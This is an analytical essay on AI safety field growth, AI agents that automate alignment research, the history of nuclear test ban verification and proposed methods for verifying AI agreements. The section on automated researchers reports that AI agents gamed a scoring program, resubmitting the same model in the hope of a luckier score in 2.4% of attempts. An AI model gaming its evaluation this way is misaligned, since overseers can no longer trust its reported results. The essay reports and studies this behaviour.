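Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that AI safety has the equivalent of 1,100 full-time workers, 600 in technical research and 500 in other work such as policy. His estimate for 2022 was 400. The two figures imply growth of 40% a year, but part of the increase may come from a fuller count, since the non-technical total rose fivefold in three years. *Field Building Analysis* gives lower annual growth rates since 2020, 21% for technical work and 30% for the rest. At those rates, the field would have reached about 1,400 people by autumn 2026.

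The table shows how large the field could be by different arrival dates, assuming it has 1,000 researchers at the end of 2026. It compares growth of 10% and 25% a year, the range MacAskill and Taylor report for the effective altruism community, with a fixed increase of 233 people a year, the average annual increase between McAleese's two estimates.

| Growth | End of 2030 (4 years) | End of 2045 (19 years) |
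|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 1,464 | 6,116 |
| 25% a year | 2,441 | 69,389 |
| 233 people a year | 1,933 | 5,433 |

The faster percentage growth rate makes the field 1.7 times as large as the slower rate does if AI arrives at the end of 2030, and 11 times as large if it arrives at the end of 2045. Most of the benefit of compounding therefore comes if AI arrives late, which a plan for early arrival leaves out.

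A field can grow by a fixed amount each year instead of compounding. McAleese found that a straight line fits the growth of non-technical work from 2010 to 2025 well, although growth picked up around 2023. The value of training one more person depends on whether growth compounds. If researchers bring in others at a rate of 25% a year, an extra 100 people in 2026 become 244 by the end of 2030 and 6,939 by the end of 2045. If the number of funded jobs limits growth instead, the extra 100 never become more than 100, and some of them take jobs that other people would have filled.

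### Mentors, leavers and money

If the field of AI safety research grew 25% a year, it would soon run short of mentors. If every newcomer came through a fellowship like MATS and 80% of fellows stayed, the field would need 31 fellows a year for every 100 researchers it already had. MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, so at the same ratio 26 of every 100 researchers would have to mentor each year. But at that growth rate, only 11% of researchers would have at least ten years' experience, even if nobody left. Nearly everyone with six or more years' experience would have to mentor every year.

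At 10% growth a year, the field needs only about 10 mentors per 100 researchers, and 39% of researchers have at least ten years' experience. Faster growth requires either less experienced mentors or more fellows per mentor. The supply of applicants is a smaller problem, at least for now. MATS had about 600 late-stage applicants for empirical research in its summer 2026 round, and a cohort has about 120 places.

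Departures also compound. A field that recruits 25% a year but loses 10% grows by 15%. It would have 1,749 people at the end of 2030 and about 14,200 at the end of 2045, compared with 2,441 and 69,389 if nobody left. Keeping people for 20 years therefore deserves as much attention as recruiting them, but fellowships mostly report where their alumni work now.

Money is the tightest limit on the field's growth. *Field Building Analysis* puts philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2024 at $110–130 million. If a researcher costs $100,000 a year, which is probably low, that would pay for about 1,200 people. A field of 6,116 researchers would cost $612 million a year, and one of 69,389 would cost $6.9 billion. Philanthropists might be able to fund the smaller field, but governments, universities and AI companies would have to pay for most of the larger one. Company budgets could shrink quickly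 if investors lost confidence in AI, and that loss of confidence is one of the things that could delay transformative AI.

### Research that AI agents already do

A student who starts training in 2027 may find that AI systems can already do the research she is learning to do. They have come close to doing this research in the part of the field where a computer can score the results.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to reduce ten known failures of AI models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, described it in a short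 paper before seeing any result, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the model, and the agents read one another's results before trying again. The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 researchers who had spent an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they proposed methods for seven of the ten failures. For each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Giving the agents a human idea as a starting point did not improve their results. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150.

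The contest gave the agents an advantage. Their score was the best of about 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck, and the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

Another of their experiments was closer to how a company would use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The audit covers only failures that researchers already know how to measure. The agents also needed monitoring, since 2.4% of 1,601 attempts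 on the main task involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score.

### Judgement about what to research

AI does worse at deciding which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. AI models were then tested on 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human expert. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, so luck could explain their results. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance even though they were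 among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

The size of the gap is uncertain because, with only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. The experts' preferences are also the only standard for a right answer, and the experts agreed with one another 53% of the time before their discussions. A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could match people.

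Tests in other fields also find gaps in AI's judgement, but their results conflict on where the gaps are. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) report that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. They also mention broader analyses that rate AI's taste in experiments above a human expert baseline.

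*IdeaTaste* (2026) found that AI models were weaker at choosing approaches than topics. It compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers that four research communities published in 2026. The models took up the same tasks as the communities but rarely the same concrete approaches. This measure penalises good ideas that nobody pursued, so a low score need not mean bad judgement. But when experts reviewed the proposals without knowing who had written them, they rated the AI proposals furthest behind the human papers on expected success.

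If these results hold, researchers who mainly run well-specified experiments will soon add little. Safety research will be short of people who can notice failures nobody has measured and build tests for them, because agents like those of Chen and colleagues cannot start without such tests. It will also need more people who can judge proposals and check results, since a handful of agents can produce hundreds of methods in a few days.

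Training in research judgement loses its value if AI masters the skill before the trainee does. If that happens by 2030, transformative AI is probably close, and a student who started in 2027 would have had little time to contribute anyway. If transformative AI arrives in 2045, there may be many years in which AI agents do the measurable work and people decide what that work should be. One researcher with good judgement could then direct far more research than anyone can today. In a late scenario, the training would be wasted only if AI acquired research judgement early and transformative AI still took many more years, for example because governments held it back.

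Some programmes already select for judgement. According to *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, about 394 of the late-stage applicants to MATS's summer 2026 cohort took a test in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. Teaching judgement may be harder, because beginners have usually learned it by doing the routine work that AI agents are taking over. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), of MIT's mathematics department, propose in *Mathematics of the Future* that graduate education and hiring rely more on talks, oral examinations, mentoring and collaborative work, and less on papers alone. Such training would take more time from AI safety mentors, who are already stretched by rapid growth.

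### Students who turn away

People who expect AI to take over their work soon may decide not to train for that work, so the field may lack them if transformative AI arrives late. Evidence from mathematics and computer science, two subjects AI safety recruits from, is consistent with this but does not prove it.

*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions, conducted in September and early October 2026. Of those who answered a question about the chance of continuing in academic mathematics, 69.9% said it had fallen over the last couple of months. Almost all the replies came before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems.

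Enrolment in American computer science programmes is falling too. MarketWatch (2026) describes a sharp recent decline after years of rapid growth, at large and small, public and private colleges across the country. Carleton College in Minnesota, where students must choose a major by the end of their second year, has 73 computer science majors in its final-year class and 34 in the year below. The decline does not come from a general shortage of students, because total undergraduate enrolment in the United States rose by 0.6% in the autumn of 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). The final enrolment figure is due in January.

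The causes are much less certain than the numbers. Brandenberger and colleagues say their survey is not a rigorous scientific exercise. It spread through departmental mailing lists and word of mouth, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. In their comments, respondents said they feared cuts in funding and jobs, and some disliked the kind of mathematics that AI leaves for people to do. Those are reasons to leave a profession even if transformative AI is 20 years away.

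The decline in computer science also began before the forecasts of late 2026. MarketWatch reports that the number of undergraduates in the subject at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell by 17% to 555 in 2025. That is still almost twice the 2015 figure, so part of the fall may be the end of a boom. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) lists the cost of study, new limits on federal graduate loans and uncertainty about AI in technical fields as pressures on enrolment. None of these sources has data on when students expect transformative AI to arrive.

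The effect on AI safety could be positive in the short run. One respondent to the mathematicians' survey was considering a move into AI safety, and a trained mathematician who makes that move could be useful within a year or two. The effect of losing undergraduates would appear much later, because a student who chooses another subject over computer science in autumn 2026 might otherwise have been leading a safety team by about 2038.

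The field may also discourage its own recruits. The multipliers in *Timelines to what?* already made a master's degree look worse than starting work immediately. Following such advice may be sensible for someone who expects early arrival, but it leaves the field with fewer experienced people if that forecast is wrong. Suppose expectations of early arrival cut the field's growth from 25% to 12.5% a year for three years, and growth then recovers. If growth compounds, the field would have about 50,600 people at the end of 2045 instead of 69,389, a loss of 27%. If the field normally adds 233 people a year and adds half as many for those three years, it would lose 350 people, or 6%.

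## Verifying the nuclear test ban, 1958 to 1996

Technology for verifying an arms agreement can take even longer to pay off than a researcher's training, as the ban on nuclear testing shows. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met to design a monitoring system in 1958, and the United Nations adopted a treaty against all nuclear explosions in 1996. The science took about ten years to reach the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, and governments then took almost three more decades to agree.

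### A conference with one explosion to study

In the 1950s, radioactive fallout from hydrogen bomb tests created public pressure for a ban. The Soviet Union wanted to stop testing first and set up controls later, but the United States wanted the controls first because it feared that a closed society could test in secret. In 1958 President Eisenhower persuaded the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to send scientists to technical talks, known as the Conference of Experts, which took place in Geneva that July and August.

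The experts soon agreed that they could detect tests in the air and the oceans from sound waves, radio waves and debris. Underground tests were harder because, if a bomb explodes deep enough to trap its debris, only seismic waves reach distant instruments, and earthquakes produce those too. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty) by Richards and Zavales (1996), the experts had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, a 1957 American test with a yield of 1.7 kilotons, equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT.

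The conference recommended a British design with 160 to 170 land stations, each with about ten seismometers. Its designer expected it to identify 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to check the rest on site. The Soviet scientists expected about 20 such cases a year and the Americans 100.

The agreement lasted less than five months. After new tests in Nevada, American officials announced in January 1959 that the system would work only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then calculated that exploding a bomb in a large cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300.

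Scientists returned to Geneva in late 1959 to discuss the new data and split entirely along national lines. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes how they drew different conclusions from the same few explosions. For a yield of Y kilotons, the Americans calculated a seismic magnitude of 3.65 + log Y. The Soviets left out some readings, recalculated others and arrived at 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. A one-kiloton explosion would therefore have a magnitude of 3.65 by the American formula and 4.2 by the Soviet one. Because weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, the Americans thought a monitoring system would have to pick out such an explosion among 25,000 earthquakes a year, and the Soviets thought 3,000. The data were thin enough to support both interpretations, and Barth found no evidence in the records that either side was insincere.

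### How seismologists tell an explosion from an earthquake

In 1958 the experts accepted only one method of telling explosions from earthquakes, which used the direction of the ground's first movement. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground should rise first at every station. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and the ground rises first at some stations and falls first at others. The method proved unreliable because background noise often hides the first movement.

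Seismologists now begin by calculating an event's location and depth from the times its waves reach different stations. If it was more than 30 kilometres down, it was an earthquake, since nobody can bury a bomb that deep. They can identify about 90% of events of magnitude 4.5 or more as earthquakes because the events were either that deep or well out at sea.

For shallow events on land, seismologists compare body waves, which travel through the Earth's interior, with surface waves, which travel along the ground. If an earthquake and an explosion produce equally strong body waves, the earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times as strong as the explosion's. The difference can be much larger. An American explosion in the Aleutian Islands in 1965 had a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9, whereas an earthquake with the same body waves would have had one of about 6.1. Magnitude scales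 are logarithmic, so the explosion's surface waves were about 160 times weaker.

Small events may produce surface waves too weak to measure, so nearby stations are essential for identifying them. Richards and Kim (2009), in *Advances in Monitoring Nuclear Weapon Testing*, describe a magnitude 3.5 shock in 1997 beneath the Kara Sea, near Russia's Arctic test site. Seismologists could compare two types of body wave recorded at stations within about 1,000 miles, compressional waves (which push and pull the rock) and shear waves (which move it from side to side). Explosions usually produce stronger compressional waves than shear waves. The ratio of the two, along with an aftershock, showed that the event was an earthquake.

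### Money for a small science

American seismology was too small to verify a test ban in 1959, when the US government appointed a panel under the scientist Lloyd Berkner to find improvements. National funding for pure seismology was about $0.7 million a year. The Berkner panel proposed about $18 million a year for better instruments and research, plus $12 million in each of two years for experimental explosions. The government funded the seismology at roughly the recommended level. Barth puts the overall increase in funding at more than thirtyfold.

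Much of the work took place under Vela Uniform, the seismic part of the Defense Department's Project Vela. It included experiments with chemical explosives and, between 1963 and 1971, seven underground nuclear explosions. Under the wider programme, the US Coast and Geodetic Survey built a worldwide network of about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States, with standard instruments. Until then, seismic records had usually been sheets of paper that few people saw outside the institution that owned them.

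The network recorded earthquakes around the world, and its data helped establish the theory of plate tectonics, which transformed the earth sciences in the 1960s. Nobody had funded the network for that purpose, and the benefit did not depend on when, or whether, governments agreed to a test ban.

### The dispute over inspections

By early 1963 the two governments were arguing mainly about how many suspicious events inspectors could investigate on Soviet territory each year. Kennedy asked for eight to ten inspections, and Khrushchev, who suspected that inspectors would spy, offered two or three. The United States eventually came down to seven, according to the Canadian peace group Science for Peace (1984). Neither side moved further. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers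 carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

The United States wanted so many inspections partly because its technical advice was wrong. In 1959 Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would look like 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew the true number was close to zero.

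American experts had also underestimated how strongly Soviet explosions would register. They took magnitude 4.75 to mean about 19 kilotons, but it later proved to mean about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, where seismic waves lose less strength. The Soviet Union's March 1960 offer to ban all underground tests at or above that magnitude would therefore have restricted its own tests far more than the Americans realised.

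Better analysis alone could not have corrected all these errors in time. The Soviet Union did not carry out its first underground nuclear test until October 1961, and seismologists worked out the comparison of body and surface waves too late to affect the talks. Richards and Zavales conclude that the greatest improvements came from monitoring real tests after 1963. Seismologists thus got much of the data they needed to verify a ban because underground testing had not been banned.

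Correct estimates might not have been enough either. Richards and Zavales doubt that two-thirds of the US Senate would have approved a complete ban, even with an agreed number of inspections. The military chiefs supported the partial treaty only on condition that extensive underground testing continued.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

Scientists kept working on verification while diplomats made little progress. After an expert meeting in Geneva in 1973, two young Swedish defence researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a monitoring system. Sweden and others pressed for a permanent body, and in July 1976 the Geneva disarmament conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Its members, from both Cold War blocs and neutral countries, worked together for 20 years.

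In *The GSE Story*, Console (2025) describes three worldwide trials from his own experience as a member of the GSE. In the 1970s, analysts measured seismograms by eye and sent the results by telex. In the first trial, in 1984, participants exchanged summary measurements of this kind. In the second, in 1991, stations also sent full recordings to four data centres, at about 3 megabytes a day. The third began in January 1995 with a prototype of a single international data centre in Arlington, Virginia, and eventually involved more than 50 countries. It also markedly improved the earthquake bulletins of two civilian agencies.

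Negotiations for a complete ban had opened in January 1994 and ended in August 1996. The conference could not reach the consensus its rules required, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September, while the third trial was still running. The prototype centre operated until 2000, and its software then went to the treaty's permanent data centre in Vienna.

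The treaty's monitoring system has 321 stations, which use seismometers or detectors for underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air, or radioactive particles and gases. Ringdal (1996) called the seismic part the most developed of the four technologies and gave much of the credit to the expert group. He had been the group's scientific secretary, but the dates support him, since the group's network was operating before the diplomats finished the treaty.

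### Detection limits and North Korea's tests

The table shows how estimates of monitoring capability changed, using figures from Richards and Zavales and from Richards and Kim.

| Date | Stations | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Existing stations | Identify 90% of events equivalent to 20 kilotons or more |
| 1958 | Proposed Geneva system | Identify 90% of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more |
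| 1959 | Same proposal, after the new Nevada tests | Identify 90% only from about 20 kilotons |
| 1960s | US worldwide network | Identify events from magnitude 4.5, about 5 kilotons in Nevada or 1 in Kazakhstan |
| 2009 | Seismic stations worldwide | Detect 90% of explosions of 1 kiloton |
| 2009 | Stations around Korea | Detect explosions of a few hundredths of a kiloton |

The 1959 estimate was much too pessimistic. Richards and Zavales calculate that the Geneva system, which nobody built, would have worked down to about magnitude 3, a tenfold improvement on the magnitude 4 that the United States said it wanted.

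The finished monitoring system faced a real test on 9 October 2006, when North Korea set off its first nuclear explosion. The yield was less than a kiloton, yet stations around the world recorded the explosion. Data from nearby stations showed that it was not an earthquake, and radioactive material later detected at a treaty station in Canada proved that it was nuclear. North Korea's 2013 test was several times larger, at about magnitude 5, and easier to detect.

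These were fairly easy cases, because North Korea announced its tests and the region has an unusually dense set of stations. A country trying to hide a test might set it off in a cavity, as Latter suggested. Richards and Kim argue that a cavity large enough for a militarily useful test would probably collapse or attract attention, for instance because satellites could see the excavated rock. Very small explosions could still escape detection, but they would be little use to a country developing larger weapons.

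### Whether technology or politics caused the delay

Technical doubt was a real obstacle until the late 1960s, but politics explains most of the delay after that. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. Seismologists could have monitored a much lower limit, but the US defence secretary insisted on at least 150.

van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, argue that American officials who opposed a ban then exaggerated the uncertainty in seismic measurements. Waves from the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan arrive stronger than waves from an equal explosion in Nevada, so analysts have to adjust for the difference. An official panel recommended only about half the adjustment that the data supported. The US government therefore overestimated Soviet yields, and from 1981 to 1990 it accused the Soviet Union of "likely"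 violations.

The Reagan administration preferred to measure the shock wave through a cable buried beside the bomb, a method that could not detect secret tests. At a joint experiment in Nevada in 1988, the cable method put an American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. Soviet seismologists, measuring from a distance, put it at 140. Paine worked for an environmental group that had installed seismic stations in the Soviet Union and campaigned on testing, so he was not a neutral observer. But he and van der Vink cite a former Reagan defence official who acknowledged that some colleagues valued the cable method because it would slow progress towards a ban.

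The treaty's timing also reflected political events. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990, and France and the United States suspended their tests in 1992. According to the European Leadership Network (2025), a promise to negotiate a test ban then helped persuade countries without nuclear weapons to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in 1995.

The earlier science still mattered because the political opportunity was short. If seismologists had started only when negotiations opened in 1994 and had needed ten years, as their predecessors had, they would have finished in about 2004. By then the US Senate had rejected the treaty, in 1999, and President George W. Bush had declared it contrary to the national interest. This comparison exaggerates the likely delay, because modern computers and ordinary earthquake research would have shortened the work. Even so, if scientists had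 waited for political support, diplomats probably could not have completed a treaty with a tested monitoring system by 1996.

Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. Nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so, including the United States, Russia and China. According to Physics World, the treaty organisation cannot send inspectors to investigate a suspicious event until they do. Some senators who voted against the treaty in 1999 said they doubted anyone could verify it, although monitoring methods were by then far better than those Eisenhower had been willing to accept.

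Most countries have nevertheless stopped testing. Since the UN vote, only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested nuclear weapons, and none of them has signed the treaty. The restraint may not last. Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, and that President Trump accused Russia and China of secret tests, which both countries deny. Funding problems also threaten the monitoring system, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

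### Baker's lessons for AI agreements

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compares the test ban with agreements that limit American and Russian nuclear arsenals and agreements that stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. In each of these three groups, the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure. That record rests on only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and it cannot include violations nobody discovered.

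Earlier, weaker verification systems failed. In the early 1990s Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon at secret sites, because international inspectors concentrated on facilities that governments had declared. Governments responded by giving inspectors wider powers. Baker found that each of the strongest systems grew out of a weaker one.

Baker makes two recommendations for agreements on training AI models with large numbers of specialised chips. Developers should create affordable ways to check those chips without exposing commercial or military secrets, and governments should set up a limited verification system early, with legal powers they can extend quickly once they have the political will. With both in place, he argues, the main foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those governments overcame in nuclear arms control. He does not claim that governments would then reach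 an agreement, and he notes that they may accept less cost and intrusion for AI than they did for nuclear weapons.

Of Baker's three cases, the test ban is the least similar to AI in how compliance can be monitored. Seismic waves cross borders, so the United States could monitor Soviet explosions and improve its methods for decades without Soviet permission. Training an AI model sends out no comparable signal. Baker's approach would therefore require inspectors to visit data centres, much as they visit nuclear plants, and engineers would need access to working chips to develop and test their methods before a treaty existed.

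## Technology for verifying agreements on AI

An inspector who visits a data centre can count the AI chips but cannot see what they are computing. The same chips can train a new model, which an agreement might forbid, or run an existing one for customers, which it might allow. Governments would need new technology to tell the two apart without exposing company or military secrets, and so far that technology exists mostly as designs and small tests. Estimates of the time needed to finish it range from several months for the simplest devices to five years or more for the hardest parts.

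### What inspectors have to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into declared and undeclared uses of chips. A company might declare, for example, that 8,000 of its chips spent three months training a certain model. Inspectors would have to confirm that the company trained the model as reported, and that the model, data and code comply with the rules, for instance by passing a required safety test.

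Undeclared use could take place alongside declared work in a data centre the inspectors know about, in a secret data centre, or on thousands of linked chips scattered across small sites.

Baker and colleagues confine these checks to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. That would cover the training of leading models and spare universities and small firms. They add that a technical rule can fail to achieve its purpose even if inspectors can verify it perfectly. For example, proof that a model took less than a certain amount of computing to train doesn't show that it is safe.

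*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends finding hidden chips by tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, so governments can monitor the supply chain, whereas a secret data centre may be hard to spot. Inspectors could start almost immediately by counting chips and installing cameras at declared sites.

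The count could still leave gaps. The most powerful consumer graphics chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, according to Harack, Trager and colleagues in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, leaves open whether anyone could use consumer chips to break an agreement.

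### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Any one of them, if complete, could confirm compliance by itself, so if all six were in place, a party would have to defeat every one to cheat undetected.

| Layer | What it does | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record which programs a chip runs | Basic versions are on sale; versions that rival states could trust need years of work |
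| Network taps | Intercept the data that chips exchange | Designs and early pilots |
| Analogue sensors | Measure power or current, for comparison with the declared work | Laboratory tests |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations safely | Governments could start soon |
| Interviews | Let inspectors question staff | Governments could start soon |
| National intelligence | Gathers evidence from agents, hacking and intercepted signals | Agencies already do this kind of work |

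Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence gathering need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. A whistleblower programme fails if a government keeps the violation within a small, loyal group, and interviews fail if those people lie well. Better lie detectors would help inspectors, but governments could also abuse them. Intelligence agencies can act without the other side's consent, though third parties may be unable to check the agencies' findings. Harack and colleagues think that methods that depend on staff are too unreliable to support an agreement on their own.

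Security features built into a chip could give the fullest view of what it does. Nvidia already sells chips with Confidential Computing, which can restrict a chip to code that both sides have approved while keeping each side's data hidden from the other. The main objection is that rival states do not trust each other's suppliers. The United States would have to rely on chips from Huawei, and China on chips from Nvidia. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the complete structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. If a supplier has built in a hidden flaw, software updates may not remove it, so a country might have to replace the chips.

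Chips that can report how they are used could also give someone power over their owners. One proposal would make a chip slow down unless it holds a valid licence, so whoever signs the licences could disable the computers of a rival or critic. Baker and colleagues accept that verification could concentrate power and expose secrets, and they recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

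### Taps and sensors

Network taps and sensors avoid part of the trust problem because engineers can add them to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) specifies a tap for every cable between a data centre and the outside world. Each tap computes a hash of all the data that passes through it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the data itself. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data inside a secure facility.

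A cheat might smuggle information out in the timing of the data or in unused parts of its address labels, so the device changes the timing and rewrites the labels using random numbers that both sides generate together. The operator may worry that the tap is itself a spying tool. A passive optical splitter therefore gives the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive, and neither side has to trust a processor that the other built.

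The design stops the results of secret computing from leaving the data centre, but not the computing itself. It would also need guards or cameras to make sure that no other cable leaves the building. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

One way to verify an agreement on AI is to use sensors to look for secret computing directly. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of data. A program learned how the current behaved when the chip was idle or running a model for users, and it flagged anything else. Although it had seen no examples of training, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. In a continuous test,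 it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary work, with a median delay of three seconds and one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

Two earlier detectors, which had learned from labelled examples of training, did worse against some disguises that were new to them. Their detection rates fell as low as 43% and 48%, although a further test restored the second detector's rate to at least 98%.

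Kimpson's method also has a serious weakness, because an operator could corrupt the recordings from which the program learns. The program sets its alarm level so that only 5% of the windows in a recording of permitted work exceed it. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training (a minute and a half) to the 340 in that recording, the alarm level rose and the program missed one disguised training run completely. It still caught undisguised training, so inspectors who tested it only with that would have thought it was working. The experiment used a single chip and a very small model, so it does not show how the method would perform across thousands of chips.

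### One check from start to finish

Sensors and taps are most useful when combined with what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator lists everything its chips did, inspectors check part of the list, and the operator then shows that too little chip time is unaccounted for to allow a violation.

Suppose an agreement forbids undeclared training runs of 3 million chip-hours or more, where a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. Inspectors have counted 10,000 chips in a data centre, which can provide 24 million chip-hours over 100 days. The operator declares that it used 15 million to train one model and 7.2 million to run models for customers, and left the other 1.8 million unused.

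During the training run, the operator saves a snapshot of the model every 1,500 chip-hours, which divides the run into 10,000 segments. It gives the inspectors hashes of every snapshot and of the data and code for every segment, so it cannot change them afterwards.

After the run, the inspectors choose 300 segments at random. The operator sends the real snapshots, data and code for those segments to a trusted cluster, a small data centre that both governments have inspected and that lets almost no information out. The cluster checks that the material matches the hashes. It then loads each segment's first snapshot, repeats the training and compares the result with the second snapshot.

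If 1% of the segments were false, checking 300 would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one. If they find none, the inspectors can be fairly confident that fewer than 100 segments are false and that less than 150,000 chip-hours were hidden in this way. Repeating 300 segments takes 450,000 chip-hours, or 3% of the original run, which would take about 38 days on a cluster of 500 similar chips.

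An operator could also declare real work but exaggerate how long it took. Suppose the trusted cluster needs only 1,350 chip-hours for a segment that the operator listed at 1,500. The operator may have run its chips less efficiently, but it could also have used the other 10% of the time, 1.5 million chip-hours in total, for something else. Suppose similar checks leave 5% of the time declared for customer work unexplained.

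| Declared use | Chip-hours declared | Chip-hours that could hide other work |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 15.0 million | 1.65 million |
| Running models for customers | 7.2 million | 0.36 million |
| Idle | 1.8 million | 0 if sensors confirm it, 1.8 million otherwise |
| Total | 24.0 million | 2.01 million with sensors, 3.81 million without |

Sensors bring the unexplained time below the 3 million chip-hours a violation would need. The check fails without them, even if the operator has told the truth.

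Several steps in this check still need research. Repeating an AI computation can give slightly different numbers, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and a cheat could exploit that tolerance. Baker and colleagues also list as unsolved how to recognise data and code that an operator has designed to pass a partial re-run while hiding something. Another open problem is estimating how efficiently a cluster should do a particular task, and the result above depends heavily on that estimate. If inspectors could not explain 20% of the training time, rather than 10%, the total would exceed 3 million even with sensors.

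### How long the technology would take

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated how long different verification measures would take to develop.

| Measure | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|
| Limiting the data that groups of chips can exchange | Under 2 years |
| Recognising permitted work from power use and similar signals | Under 2 years |
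| Adding a secure processor and tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips | 1–3 years |
| Designing more secure chips and waiting for them to fill the installed stock | 2–5 years |
| Developing chips that can run models but not train them | At least 2 years, plus mass production |
| Building a data centre that rival states both trust | Possibly years of collaboration |
| Protecting model weights against the most capable states | Possibly many years |

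The secure processor and enclosure are a form of flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The processor sits beside the AI chip and can save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it exchanges data with. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it can destroy the chip. Because the secure processor does much less work than the AI chip, its design can be simpler and easier to inspect.

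Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, appear in the table because anyone who steals them can run the model on chips that inspectors do not monitor. An agreement about how people use a dangerous model would then be very hard to verify.

Some of these lead times are serial, so more money or people cannot shorten them much. Engineers have to design a new chip before a factory can make it, and old chips stay in use until their owners replace them. Governments can shorten the wait by paying for add-on devices, which do not depend on a new generation of chips.

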